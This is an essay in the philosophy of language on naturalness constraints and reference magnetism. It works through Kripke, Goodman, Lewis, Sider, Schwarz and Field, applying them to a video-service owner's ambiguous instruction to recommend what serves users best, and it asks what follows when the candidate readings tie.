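# When Naturalness Cannot Choose Between Readings of an Instruction

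## What a naturalness constraint on meaning is

In the philosophy of language, a naturalness constraint is a rule for choosing among the possible meanings of some words. Under this rule, when several candidates fit the way people use the words equally well, the most natural candidate is the correct one. For example, suppose the owner of a video service tells the staff to recommend to each user "the videos that serve that user best". The staff might take this to mean user satisfaction, which is how pleased the user is with the service, as felt or reported at the time. They might take it to mean user welfare, which is how well the user's life goes. Or they might go by satisfaction until the end of 2029 and by welfare from 1 January 2030.

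Each of these is a reading of the instruction, meaning a way of taking it that is specific enough to settle which acts comply. If a student would happily watch three more hours of videos the night before an exam, satisfaction favours more videos, while welfare favours stopping. On the dated reading, staff should keep the videos coming if the exam is in 2027 and hold back if it is in 2031. Nobody would take the instruction that way, but it is hard to say why doing so would be a mistake. The owner never mentioned 2030, but she never ruled it out either, and until then staff who follow the dated reading do exactly what staff who care only about satisfaction would do. Philosophers call such a reading gerrymandered because it uses an arbitrary clause to join unlike cases.

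### Plus and quus, green and grue

The standard example of the problem comes from arithmetic. Saul Kripke gave it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) builds its survey around it. Imagine a woman whose sums have so far involved only numbers below 57. (Everybody's sums stay below some number, so the choice of 57 is harmless.) She now meets "68 + 57" for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this is wrong. In the past, the sceptic suggests, she used "plus" for a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short:

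x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If she wants to go on using the word as she always has, she should answer 5.

Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but the sceptic asks for a fact about the woman that makes it false, and such a fact is hard to find. Her past sums don't help, because every one of them is also a correct quaddition. She may appeal to a general rule that she learned at school, but the rule consists of more words, which the sceptic can also interpret in a deviant way. If she replies that she was disposed to answer 125 all along, the sceptic redefines quaddition so that it differs from addition only at numbers too large for her to have any disposition to add them. Better memory would not help, because the sceptic already lets her recall everything she ever did or thought. Kripke considers several other candidates, including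 the greater simplicity of addition and a primitive, unanalysable state of meaning addition, and the sceptic rejects them all.

Nelson Goodman had produced a similar pair in 1954 to make a point about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines an object as grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Let t be the start of 2030. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. These emeralds give us good reason to think that all emeralds are green but no good reason to think that all emeralds are grue, although both hypotheses agree with every observation so far.

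The same pair raises the sceptic's problem again for a theory of meaning. Anything that people observe before 2030 is green if and only if it is grue. So whenever an English speaker has correctly called something "green", or correctly refused to, they would have been just as correct if the word had meant grue.

### Use plus eligibility

The facts the sceptic rejected were all about the speaker. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that reference depends partly on what speakers do in language and thought, and partly on the thing they refer to. Some things are more eligible to be meant than others, which he explains by the naturalness of the properties involved. What speakers do determines fit with use, which is how well a candidate meaning agrees with what they say and are disposed to say. On his account, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that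 does best on fit and eligibility taken together.

The account supports the answer most people would give to Kripke's case, which is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different. Philosophers tend to dismiss this answer, but Lewis thinks it is right. It requires a theory of properties on which instances of adding are really alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. Addition is not a fundamental property like unit charge, but quaddition is addition with an extra case attached, and so it is "worse by a disjunction". Past use fits addition and quaddition equally well, so the greater naturalness of addition settles which one is meant.

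The constraint decides only by default, and what a person says and thinks can override it. Lewis imagines someone who decides, for the fun of teasing philosophers, to take up quadding from tomorrow, and who tells himself so explicitly. Addition then no longer fits what he says and thinks, so he means quaddition even though it is disjunctive. The word "grue" likewise means grue. Naturalness counts against reading a change of date into an instruction that doesn't mention one, but the owner of the video service could have written "satisfaction until the end of 2029, welfare after that", and the staff would then have had an odd instruction with a plain meaning.

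On Lewis's view, what the woman meant by "plus" just is the candidate with the best score. There is no separate fact about her meaning that an interpreter could use naturalness to guess. Lewis rejects the idea that the constraint describes a tendency of human minds to favour natural properties, or that it is advice for guessing what people have in mind. This matters for the reply to the sceptic, who asked for a fact about what she meant. A preference for simple guesses would not supply one, because a guess can be right only if such a fact already exists.

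### What makes one property more natural than another

Here, "natural" marks real similarity among the things that have a property, rather than meaning "not man-made". In an example that Dorr and Hawthorne attribute to Lewis in *Naturalness*, negative charge ranks far above the property that a thing has if it either carries a negative charge or belongs to a spoon. Philosophers who use the notion generally take the ranking to be objective, in the sense that green would still have been more natural than grue if human interests had been different or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, if intelligent life had never existed.

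The perfectly natural properties rank highest. Lewis identifies them with the fundamental properties, which he expects physics to discover, and his usual examples are mass and charge. Other properties rank lower the longer their definitions are. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) defines a property's degree of naturalness as the length of its shortest definition in a language that has some logical vocabulary and whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. A lower degree therefore means a more natural property. One might measure length by counting connectives. If having a positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then having a positive charge and a mass of one kilogram has degree 1, because its definition contains one connective, "and". Williams then suggests adding up the degrees of all the meanings that an interpretation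 assigns to single words. The interpretation with the lowest total is the most eligible.

Most words in an instruction stand for properties far down this ranking. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. Even grue things rank far above the countless classes whose members have little in common. Defining cats, pencils or puddles in terms of the most natural properties would take a long chain of definitions. People still mean cats by "cat", because no candidate closer to physics fits what they say about cats nearly as well.

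Reference magnetism is the general idea that natural properties are easier to mean. Williams states it without presupposing the rest of Lewis's theory. Suppose two interpretations of a language account equally well for how people use it, and differ only in whether one word refers to *a* or to *b*. If the word in fact refers to *a*, and all similar cases are resolved the same way, then *a* is reference-magnetic. Lewis goes further, holding that naturalness is what resolves these cases and that it can also make up for some loss of fit with use. The naturalness constraint is weaker than Lewis's view. Roughly as Chalmers formulates it in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, it says that when several candidates are equally well qualified on other grounds, the most natural one is the referent.

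### Why Lewis wanted the constraint

Quaddition concerns one word. Lewis had a larger worry, which he took from Hilary Putnam: if fit were the only test, almost any word could refer to almost anything. A permutation of objects shows how. Williams presents the argument with the French sentence "la neige est blanche", but an English version with two objects will do. Pair the snow on the roof with the coal in the cellar, so that each is the other's partner, and let everything else be its own partner. Then reinterpret English as follows:

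- "the snow" refers to the coal, and "the coal" refers to the snow;
- "is white" applies to a thing just when that thing's partner is white.

On this interpretation, "The snow is white" is about the coal, and it is true just when the coal's partner is white. The coal's partner is the snow, so the sentence is true in the same situations as before. If we reinterpret the other words in the same way, every English sentence keeps its truth conditions. People assert, ask and command with whole sentences, so their use of language fits the permuted interpretation as well as the ordinary one. Yet "the snow" plainly does not refer to the coal. Lewis's explanation is that being white is more natural than having a white partner, since defining the latter requires mentioning whiteness and also describing the pairing.

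A permutation alone does not change what an instruction requires. It changes what the words in "Clear the snow" refer to but preserves the content of the whole command, so someone who follows it under the permuted interpretation still clears the snow. For compliance, the two interpretations give the same reading. A problem arises if the same freedom of interpretation extends to what people want, as Lewis argues it does.

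He describes a person by two functions. C gives each possible world a probability, and V gives each world a score for how desirable it is. The person does whatever has the highest expected score, given the evidence. Two worlds are equivalent if the person's evidence and behaviour are the same in both. What the person does depends only on the total probability of each class of equivalent worlds and the expected score within it, not on which world in the class has which numbers. We can therefore take a world in which a distant friend is thriving and an equivalent world in which the friend is miserable and the person never finds out, and swap their probabilities and scores. The new interpretation predicts the same actions as the old one, but under it the person may wish for the friend's secret misery.

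Lewis's remedy is to presume that people want and believe reasonable things, where naturalness is one part of what is reasonable. We should credit a person with a basic desire for long life, not with a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks. The Monday clause is clearly unnatural. But misery seems no more gerrymandered than happiness, so some broader principle of charity has to exclude the wish for the friend's misery. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) makes the point with one of Lewis's examples, noting that a desire for a saucer of mud is bizarre, although a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Naturalness therefore excludes only the crazy interpretations that are crazy because they are gerrymandered.

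### What the constraint does for an instruction

The dated reading of the video service's instruction is crazy in just that way. Its definition has to include definitions of both satisfaction and welfare, plus a date and an "or". Unless there is some unexpected shortcut, it is longer than a definition of satisfaction alone, and we can see this without knowing how long a definition of satisfaction would be. Satisfaction also fits everything the owner has said at least as well. So the constraint rules out the dated reading, along with an unlimited number of similar readings that switch between satisfaction and welfare in 2031, on a Tuesday, or for users whose surnames begin with Q.

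The definitions of satisfaction and welfare are not related in that way, since neither plainly contains the other with something added. Ranking them would require measuring how natural each is, and Lewis's account does not guarantee that one would rank higher. In *Putnam's Paradox* he accepts what he calls moderate indeterminacy, in which rival interpretations have much in common and nothing makes one of them the right one. He cites Newton's word "mass", an example due to Hartry Field. Later physics distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, which includes kinetic energy, and Newton's usage fits both. Williams is inclined to think that Newton meant rest mass all along, the quantity that physicists now find more interesting, so it is open to dispute whether this example is a tie. But the theory does allow ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several interpretations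 share first place, all of them are admissible and the language is to that extent indeterminate. The constraint will shorten a list of readings but may leave more than one.

The constraint is controversial. Some philosophers deny that properties have any ranking independent of human interests. Chalmers argues that naturalness helps to fix reference only to the extent that speakers' considered judgements give it a role, as when they judge that fool's gold is not gold. Schwarz thinks that Lewis's theory of meaning could drop the constraint without great damage. But even if the constraint is true, it may favour neither satisfaction nor welfare, in which case refuting these critics would not tell the staff which videos to recommend.

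## How to tell that two readings are equally natural

The staff of the video service could use four steps to test whether satisfaction and welfare are equally natural readings of the instruction. They list the possible readings, remove any that fit badly with how the owner and other speakers use the words, and compare the rest for naturalness. Then they look for a new reading that does better than all those still on the list. If two readings remain, neither is more natural than the other, and no new reading does better, the two tie.

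These steps come from an argument about personal identity. In *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, Sider (2001) asks what makes somebody today the same person as somebody who was alive twenty years ago. One traditional answer is that you go where your mental life goes (psychological continuity), and the rival answer is that you go where your body goes (bodily continuity). Sider thinks neither answer is correct, because what we mean by "person" isn't definite enough to favour one over the other.

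### Sider's argument

He states the argument for any disputed term T:

1. T has several candidate meanings, one for each of the conflicting theories about T.
2. None of these candidates fits use better than the others.
3. None of them is more eligible than the others.
4. No other candidate combines fit and eligibility as well as these do.
5. Use and eligibility together determine meaning.
6. So T is indeterminate among these candidates, and there is no fact of the matter as to which theory is correct.

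Whether "person" has several candidate meanings depends on what exists. Some metaphysicians hold that a person extends through time as well as space and is made up of momentary stages. They usually add that almost any combination of stages makes up an object. On this view there are body-persons, whose stages share a continuous body, and psychological-persons, whose stages share a continuous mental life. There are even objects whose stages follow the body in North America and the mind on every other continent, much like the dated reading but with the switch depending on place instead of time. Since all of these exist, the only open question is which of them we call persons. Sider finds a similar range of candidates in several other theories of how things persist. But if only one object sits in your chair, with no temporal parts and nothing else sharing its place, we can point at that object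 and ask whether it would survive losing its memories. The answer then depends on the object and not on our choice of words. The same holds if each of us is a simple soul. Sider therefore makes his conclusion conditional on the truth of some theory with several candidates.

Instructions usually meet this condition more easily. Sider observes that utilitarians and Kantians both accept that the properties of maximising utility and conforming to the categorical imperative exist. They disagree about which one is moral rightness. Similarly, nobody in the video service has to doubt that satisfaction or welfare exists.

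Mind and body rarely separate, so most of what we say about persons fits both theories. The evidence that the theories fit equally well comes from the exceptions, where we talk both ways. At a funeral, people say "Grandpa is gone", and they also say that Grandpa is there in the casket. When pressed on which is literally correct, they tend to answer that in a sense he is there and in a sense he isn't.

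Imaginary cases give the same result. Sider takes one from Bernard Williams (not the Williams who measures naturalness by length of definition). An experimenter moves A's memories into B's body and then tortures A's body. If A imagines waking up in B's body, he feels lucky to have escaped. But if the experimenter tells A that he will be tortured tomorrow, A is not comforted to hear that he will first lose his memories and then acquire somebody else's. The events are the same in both versions, so the same person can reach either judgement depending on how the story is told. Sider counts our dispositions to react to imaginary cases as part of use, so he tentatively concludes from these shifting reactions that use favours neither theory. He is tentative because a new thought experiment might still favour one of them.

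Sider considers two ways in which one candidate might be more eligible than the other. First, it might be a perfectly natural kind over and above anything in physics. He rejects this because physics has been so successful in accounting for everything else. Second, it might have a less complicated or less disjunctive basis in the physical properties. To Sider the candidates look equal in this respect, and he compares someone who denies this to someone who claims that Victorian houses are a more natural kind than Tudor houses. He judges this by eye and doesn't try to measure anything. He allows that further philosophy might show that one theory is more complicated, but he notes that the puzzle cases have hardly changed in hundreds of years.

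The obvious third candidate counts people as the same if they are either psychologically or bodily continuous. It is slightly less natural than either pure theory, because it is a disjunction of them, and it fits use less well. It predicts every case in which we are inclined to say "same person", but we are sometimes inclined to say "not the same person". In the frame of mind in which A fears the torture, we judge that A will be the person in A's body and won't be the person in B's body. The disjunctive theory gets the second judgement wrong. A criterion with no connection to mind or body would fit much worse, and only extraordinary naturalness could make up for that.

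Sider assumes Lewis's account, on which use and eligibility determine meaning. Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, points out that this assumption narrows what "no fact of the matter" can mean. It leaves out pragmatic facts, such as what we know from experience about how a particular speaker talks. That would be a serious omission when interpreting an instruction. If the owner of the video service spent last month complaining about users who stay up until four in the morning, her staff have some reason to think she had welfare in mind. The simplest remedy is to count such facts as part of use and consult them before concluding that two readings fit equally well.

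Sider does not conclude that there is "no fact of the matter" whenever an argument runs long. Cosmologists might never find out whether the universe will end in a big crunch, but there is an answer, because the candidate meanings of terms in physics are not in general equally natural. He also exempts questions about what exists, since he thinks "exists", used without restriction, has only one candidate meaning. In ethics, he suspects new cases will keep turning up and will favour one theory over another. Even where the argument works, he says, showing that two candidates tie takes as much philosophy as showing that one of them wins. So the staff cannot infer a tie just because they have been arguing about the instruction since Tuesday.

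### Running the test on an instruction

The owner told her staff to recommend "the videos that serve that user best". Their list of readings might include satisfaction, welfare and the dated mixture of the two. It might also include the videos that keep playing longest on that user's screen and the videos that load fastest, since engineers say a computer "serves" files.

The last two readings don't match how people use the words. An owner talking about recommendations would not thank her staff for choosing a ten-second clip on the grounds that it loads immediately. Nobody would say the service is serving a user well when he has been asleep since the second episode.

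Whether two readings fit equally well depends on what we count as use. Drobňák argues that green and grue fit the word "grue" equally well before the crucial date, because until then speakers apply the word only to things that are both. Since green is more natural, the theory that naturalness decides between candidates that fit use equally well seems to imply that "grue" means green, and he takes this to refute the theory. But people who use "grue" learned it from a definition that mentions the date, and would repeat it if asked. If we also count explanations and corrections as use, grue fits better and we don't need naturalness to choose. In the same way, the staff should consider how the owner answers their questions, how she corrects them, and what she would say about the student with an exam in the morning.

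Suppose that satisfaction and welfare come out of this equally well, and that the dated reading has survived too. The staff now have to compare the three for naturalness, and a toy calculation can show what may happen. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows how to define satisfaction in terms of mass and charge. Costs are counts of connectives, as before, and a cheaper reading is a more natural one. Let A be satisfaction, B be welfare, and D be "before 2030". The dated reading is then:

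(A and D) or (B and not D)

This joins A and B with four connectives, namely "and", "or", "and" and "not". (It treats the date as free, which is generous.)

Suppose we write our definitions in a vocabulary with many words for feelings, where A's definition has length 6 and B's has length 8. The dated reading then has length 6 + 8 + 4 = 18. Suppose that in a vocabulary with many words for health and for how living things function, A has length 9 and B has length 7. The dated reading then has length 9 + 7 + 4 = 20. It is the longest of the three in both vocabularies, as it will be in any vocabulary where it can't be defined without defining A and B. But A is shorter than B by 2 in the feelings vocabulary and longer by 2 in the health vocabulary.

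The staff must also look for further readings. One might be disjunctive, so that a recommendation complies if it is best for satisfaction or best for welfare. Its complexity is 15 in the feelings vocabulary and 17 in the health vocabulary, so it is less natural than either pure reading. It also fits use poorly, as Sider's disjunctive person does. Someone who has welfare in mind would blame the staff for offering the student three more hours, which the disjunctive reading permits. Replacing the "or" with an "and" leaves the complexity the same, and on the night before the exam there may be no video that qualifies. A more serious rival is "the videos that the user would choose if she kept tomorrow in mind". It isn't built out of A and B, so this arithmetic doesn't rule it out, and the staff can't call the result a tie until they have compared it with the two pure readings.

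### What the count assumes

We could make the dated reading score lowest by choosing a more contrived vocabulary. Suppose the basic word M means satisfaction before 2030 and welfare afterwards, and the basic word N means welfare before 2030 and satisfaction afterwards. M then scores 0 because it needs no definition. Satisfaction has to be defined as "(M and D) or (N and not D)", which scores 4, and welfare also scores 4.

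Lewis knew this problem from his account of the laws of nature, on which the laws are the generalisations in the theory that best combines simplicity and information. Williams explains that a trick could ruin this account. If we define a predicate F to mean "is such that physical theory T holds", we can replace all of T with the sentence "Something is F", and no theory could be simpler than that. Lewis's answer was to compare theories only in a vocabulary whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, which excludes F, M and N.

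A believer in one privileged vocabulary would make the same reply about satisfaction and welfare. On this view, the feelings vocabulary and the health vocabulary are probably both wrong, and in the right one, either A or B is more natural or they are exactly equally natural. The change of order in the toy example would then show only that a wrong vocabulary can mislead us, which nobody disputes.

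This reply needs the right logical words as well as the right predicates. Williams suggests that the language Lewis's account requires might contain "and" and "not", but he doesn't list "or". Without "or", we must write "p or q" as "not (not p and not q)", which uses four connectives instead of one. Suppose that in the feelings vocabulary the definition of satisfaction contains one "or" and the definition of welfare contains none. Removing "or" then raises satisfaction from 6 to 9 and leaves welfare at 8, so their order changes even though the predicates are the same.

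| Vocabulary (toy costs) | Satisfaction | Welfare | Dated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Health | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| Feelings, without "or" | 9 | 8 | 24 |
| M and N as basic words | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Williams reports that Sider has proposed extending the naturalness ranking from properties to entities of every category, so that the privileged language also has a privileged logical vocabulary. This would settle whether "or" belongs in that vocabulary, but to accept the proposal we would have to believe much more than that some properties mark real similarities.

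Even then, we could not calculate how natural each reading is. Williams admits that he doesn't "have a clue" what a microphysical definition of shoes or string would be. One of the alternatives he considers would bring such definitions within reach by allowing geology, biology and ecology to have perfectly natural properties of their own. But if biology supplies terms for health and physics has no terms for feelings, this decision may be what makes welfare the more natural reading, and someone who prefers satisfaction will want an argument for it.

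Another alternative is to take plain English as the base. "Satisfaction" and "welfare" are both English words, so neither needs a definition and they count as equally natural. Williams objects that this is arbitrary, since we could have chosen French or Mandarin. It also gives false results. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" a little further towards blue than English speakers apply "green". Their word then presumably stands for a slightly bluer colour. But if whatever has an English name is a reference magnet, "vert" will refer to green instead.

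Brian Weatherson, whose proposal Drobňák examines, looks at evidence instead of definitions and suggests that a property is more natural the less evidence we need to form beliefs about it. Drobňák replies that the result depends on which evidence we collect, and gives the example of vanilla essence. If we go by taste, the most natural class contains everything that tastes of vanilla. But chemical analysis reveals two compounds, vanillin and ethylvanillin, and by that evidence either one alone is a more natural class than the two together. The chemical classification might be useful to a laboratory, but not to a cook whose recipe calls for vanilla essence.

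Someone who doubts that there is one privileged vocabulary can still reject M and N because they group unlike things together. Suppose she accepts both the feelings vocabulary and the health vocabulary, and calls one reading more natural than another only if it is simpler to state in both. She can then say that satisfaction and welfare are each more natural than the dated reading, but not that either is more natural than the other, or that the two are equally natural.

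### Exact ties, near ties and readings that cannot be ranked

Two readings are *exactly tied* if they fit use equally well and are equally natural. They are *nearly tied* if one leads by a very small margin. They are *unrankable in naturalness* if neither is more natural and they aren't equally natural. Sider's premise requires only that no candidate be more eligible than the rest, so it is true of exact ties and unrankable readings but, strictly speaking, false of near ties in naturalness.

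A small improvement to one reading can show whether two readings are exactly tied or unrankable. Suppose someone finds a way to define satisfaction with one fewer connective. If satisfaction and welfare were exactly tied, satisfaction is now more natural. If they were unrankable because their order differed between the two vocabularies, they remain unrankable. The length of satisfaction's definition falls from 6 to 5 in the feelings vocabulary, where it was already shorter than welfare's at 8, and from 9 to 8 in the health vocabulary, where welfare's is still shorter at 7.

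Readings can also be unrankable because an instruction has several open words. The owner's instruction leaves open what it is to "serve" someone, whether the "user" is the person who pays or the person on the sofa, and perhaps what "best" covers. Williams shows what can go wrong, using a small language with only three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human". He compares three interpretations that give these words different meanings. Suppose that we can put the meanings of each word in order of naturalness, as follows:

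| Word | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 | Interpretation 3 |
| tree | Interpretation 2 | Interpretation 3 | Interpretation 1 |
| human | Interpretation 3 | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 |

Interpretation 1 beats interpretation 2 on two of the three words, interpretation 2 beats interpretation 3 on two, and interpretation 3 beats interpretation 1 on two. So if we go by a majority of words, each interpretation loses to another. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Williams notes that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of Arrow's theorem also poses a problem here. Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

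The cycle disappears if we score the meanings numerically instead of only ranking them. Let the most natural meaning of each word score 1, the middle one 2 and the least natural 3. Each of the three interpretations then totals 6, so they are exactly tied. If any one of the nine scores were slightly lower, there would be a single winner. Lewis can add scores because he measures naturalness by length of definition, which is a number. Some philosophers take "more natural than" as basic, so they have only an order and would need to justify adding anything up.

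### Three strengths of magnetism

What follows from a lead in naturalness depends on how strong magnetism is. Schwarz, in *Reference Magnetism*, distinguishes three versions:

- On *weak* magnetism, naturalness matters only when use leaves several candidates open, and the word then refers to the most natural of them.
- On *intermediate* magnetism, a word refers to whatever strikes the best balance between fit and naturalness. A more natural candidate can therefore win although it fits use somewhat less well.
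- On *strong* magnetism, naturalness always comes first, and fit matters only among candidates that are equally natural.

The naturalness constraint is a weak version, and Lewis's theory in *Putnam's Paradox* is an intermediate one. (Chalmers also speaks of weak and strong reference magnetism, but he means something else. For him the question is whether naturalness matters only because speakers' own beliefs give it a role.) Applied to two readings A and B, the three versions give these results:

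| Situation | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fit, equal naturalness | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Equal fit, A slightly more natural | A | A | A |
| B fits slightly better, A slightly more natural | B | Depends on how much fit a gain in naturalness is worth | A |
| Equal fit, naturalness unrankable | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| B fits slightly better, naturalness unrankable | B | Neither, unless B's lead in fit is large | Neither |

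The bottom right entry is odd because strong magnetism, as Schwarz defines it, takes use into account only when the candidates are equally natural, and candidates that can't be ranked are not equally natural. A defender could easily amend the definition, but there is little reason to. Schwarz asks us to suppose that redness is so magnetic that every colour word refers to it. "That book is blue" would then mean that the book is red, even though the speaker believes it is blue, the hearer comes to believe the same, and both will look for a blue book on the shelf. Chalmers borrows a similar example from John Hawthorne, in which "Europe" refers to a rectangle because rectangles are simpler than the region on the map. Nobody has a reason to accept a theory that makes most people wrong about the borders of Europe in this way.

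Intermediate magnetism is harder to assess, because its results depend on how much weight naturalness gets, and nobody has settled that. Drobňák repeats Schwarz's example of a community that eats only root vegetables and one rare kind of mushroom, and has a word for food that covers both. The root vegetables alone are a much more natural category. If naturalness counts for enough, the word applies only to them, and someone who obeys the order "Bring all the food" may leave the mushrooms behind, which is plainly the wrong result. An intermediate magnetist can avoid this by making naturalness count for less, but then he should say how much less. Sider calls the weighting important but sets it aside.

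The right weighting may differ from word to word. Sider (2014), in *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, considers conceding that magnetism is sometimes too weak to outweigh charity, the pressure to interpret people so that what they find obvious comes out true. He also describes a view on which people use theoretical terms such as "charge" more or less deliberately to pick out a real division in nature, and charity matters less for these terms than for words like "sofa" and "game". "Serve" and "user" are more like "sofa". If this view is correct, naturalness can seldom outweigh fit in an everyday instruction, though it might in "Measure the charge on the sphere".

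So for most instructions, weak magnetism is the version to consider. Schwarz points out that it is also the only version the usual argument supports. That argument starts from words whose reference is definite although use doesn't settle it, and such words show at most that naturalness settles reference where use doesn't. Schwarz doubts that we need even this, and asks what would be wrong with leaving the reference indeterminate. Elsewhere Schwarz asks why the correct assignment of meanings should be the most natural one and not, say, the second-most natural. A good reason not to leave "plus" indeterminate is that it is very hard to believe that nobody has ever definitely meant addition. It is much easier to believe that the owner of a video service never definitely meant satisfaction or welfare.

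### Whether exact ties are too rare to matter

A definition of welfare in the language of physics would be enormously long, perhaps with many millions of connectives, and so would a definition of satisfaction. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both had exactly the same number of connectives. So if naturalness decides between readings that fit equally well, one of these two is almost certainly more natural, and weak magnetism implies that it is the correct one. We could never find out which it was. But some philosophers believe that "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, and they may accept an undiscoverable fact about "serve" too.

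In a footnote about fit with use, Sider replies to a similar objection by suggesting that if one candidate wins by a very narrow margin, we might still call the term partially indeterminate, because the relation between words and their meanings may itself be a matter of degree. We can say the same about naturalness. The dated reading has 18 connectives and satisfaction has 6, so the instruction definitely doesn't mean the dated reading. A lead of one connective in ten million would leave the choice between satisfaction and welfare almost entirely open. This seems sensible, but it gives up the simple rule that the most natural candidate is the correct one. It also needs an account of how large a lead makes a meaning fully determinate, which Sider's footnote does not supply.

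A better reply is that readings can tie without coincidence. The objection assumes that every reading has a single degree of naturalness, so any two readings can be ranked. Williams makes this assumption when he measures naturalness in whole numbers, and he says it is an assumption. If there are several acceptable vocabularies, or if we have only an ordering to work with, two readings may be unrankable and will stay so after small changes to either. Someone who believes in one privileged vocabulary and one correct way of measuring length cannot give this reply, and has to accept either partial indeterminacy or a fact that nobody could know.

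Jared Warren's *Reference Magnetism Does Not Exist* argues that a lead in naturalness counts for nothing, whatever its size. Warren grants for the sake of argument that some properties are more natural than others, but he argues that the supposed force of magnetism is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation is that there is no such force. Lewis's man who takes up quadding to tease philosophers, for example, overcomes the pull of addition just by deciding to. If any advantage in fit, however slight, can defeat naturalness, we may wonder what naturalness contributes.

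This counts most against intermediate magnetism, on which naturalness must be able to make up for at least some loss of fit. Weak magnetists can answer that naturalness only breaks ties, as goal difference does in many football leagues. No goal difference can make up for being one point behind, but it decides the title when two teams finish level on points. Warren's supporters can reply that we need evidence that meaning has such a tie-breaker, which is difficult to get. Our best evidence is that people judge, on reflection, that "plus" means addition. Chalmers, who attributes such judgements to the speakers' own theories, finds it suspicious that a separate tie-breaking rule should match them so neatly. He observes that such a rule might have to fix the reference of only one word, "natural", after which the speakers' own theories could fix the reference of the others.

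If Warren is right, ties are far more common than the objection implies, because any two readings that fit use equally well are tied. That would include satisfaction and the dated reading, unless something else about the owner excludes the latter. Schwarz thinks that what we know about people in general would usually be enough to exclude such readings. We don't need a theory of naturalness to know that a woman who orders mushroom soup doesn't want one that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, since hardly anyone has ever wanted that. Hardly anyone wants a video service to change its purpose at midnight on New Year's Eve, either. But wanting users to be satisfied and wanting them to live well are both common, so this knowledge may not help us choose between satisfaction and welfare.

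## What an instruction says when its readings tie

Suppose that satisfaction and welfare tie as readings of the owner's instruction. On the night before the exam, an employee, Tom, offers the student three more hours of comedies, because nothing else would please her as much. If the owner's words are indeterminate between the two readings, there is no fact about whether Tom has done what she told him to do. A similar answer is that "serve" refers partly to satisfaction and partly to welfare. But some philosophers would say that the owner meant exactly one of them and nobody can find out which. Others would say that her meaning one of them is a basic fact about her, which doesn't consist in anything else.

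### Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field discussed the best-known case of such a tie in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Before Einstein, physicists took for granted that a body's mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving. They also held that momentum is mass times velocity. In relativity theory no single quantity fits both beliefs. Rest mass is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but it grows as the body speeds up:

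relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion. Newton and his followers therefore had no need to choose between them. Williams thinks Field makes a good case that their use of "mass" was evenly balanced between the two. Field concluded that the word did not determinately refer to either quantity.

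McGee (2005), in *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, points out that it took a new theory from Einstein, in which rest mass and relativistic mass were each useful, to show that there were two quantities. If different ways of measuring mass had merely given different results, physicists could have said that there was one quantity and that some methods measured it badly. Similarly, if star ratings and sleep diaries disagree about how well the video service is serving its users, the staff should not assume that the instruction has two meanings. The owner may have had one thing in mind that star ratings measure badly. McGee adds that Socrates could have calmed Thrasymachus, who said that justice is the advantage of the stronger, by granting him his own conception of justice, but Socrates told him he was wrong. An employee who finds a second meaning whenever he is losing an argument should also be told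 he is wrong.

Williams disagrees with Field and thinks Newton meant rest mass, because physicists now generally use "mass" for that quantity, which doesn't depend on the observer's frame of reference. So when we say today that Newton had a theory of mass, we take him to have meant rest mass. If that is right, the two candidates fit use equally well but never fully tied, because rest mass was the more natural one and that decided between them.

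Newton's case shows how naturalness could break a tie between meanings that fit a word's use equally well, but it is only modest evidence that it does. We report Newton's views in our own vocabulary, and if physicists had kept the word "mass" for relativistic mass, we might now be just as confident that he meant relativistic mass. Williams also notes that a causal theory of reference could give the same result. If rest mass affected Newtonian scales and balances and relativistic mass did not, that causal connection would be enough to make "mass" refer to rest mass, without any appeal to naturalness.

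### Referring partly to each

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's own proposal is that Newtonian "mass" partially refers to, or partially denotes, both quantities. Partial denotation differs from ordinary ambiguity because somebody who says "bank" knows that the word has two uses and can tell you which she intends. No Newtonian could have done that with "mass". It also differs from having no reference at all, since "mass" partially denotes these two quantities and not, for example, electric charge.

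When two candidate meanings of a word tie, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both candidates, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Mass does not vary with speed" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is also neither, because it is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass. But joining the two sentences with "and" gives a false sentence, because each candidate makes one half of it false. Newtonian physics therefore contained a mistake, although we can't say that either sentence on its own was the mistake.

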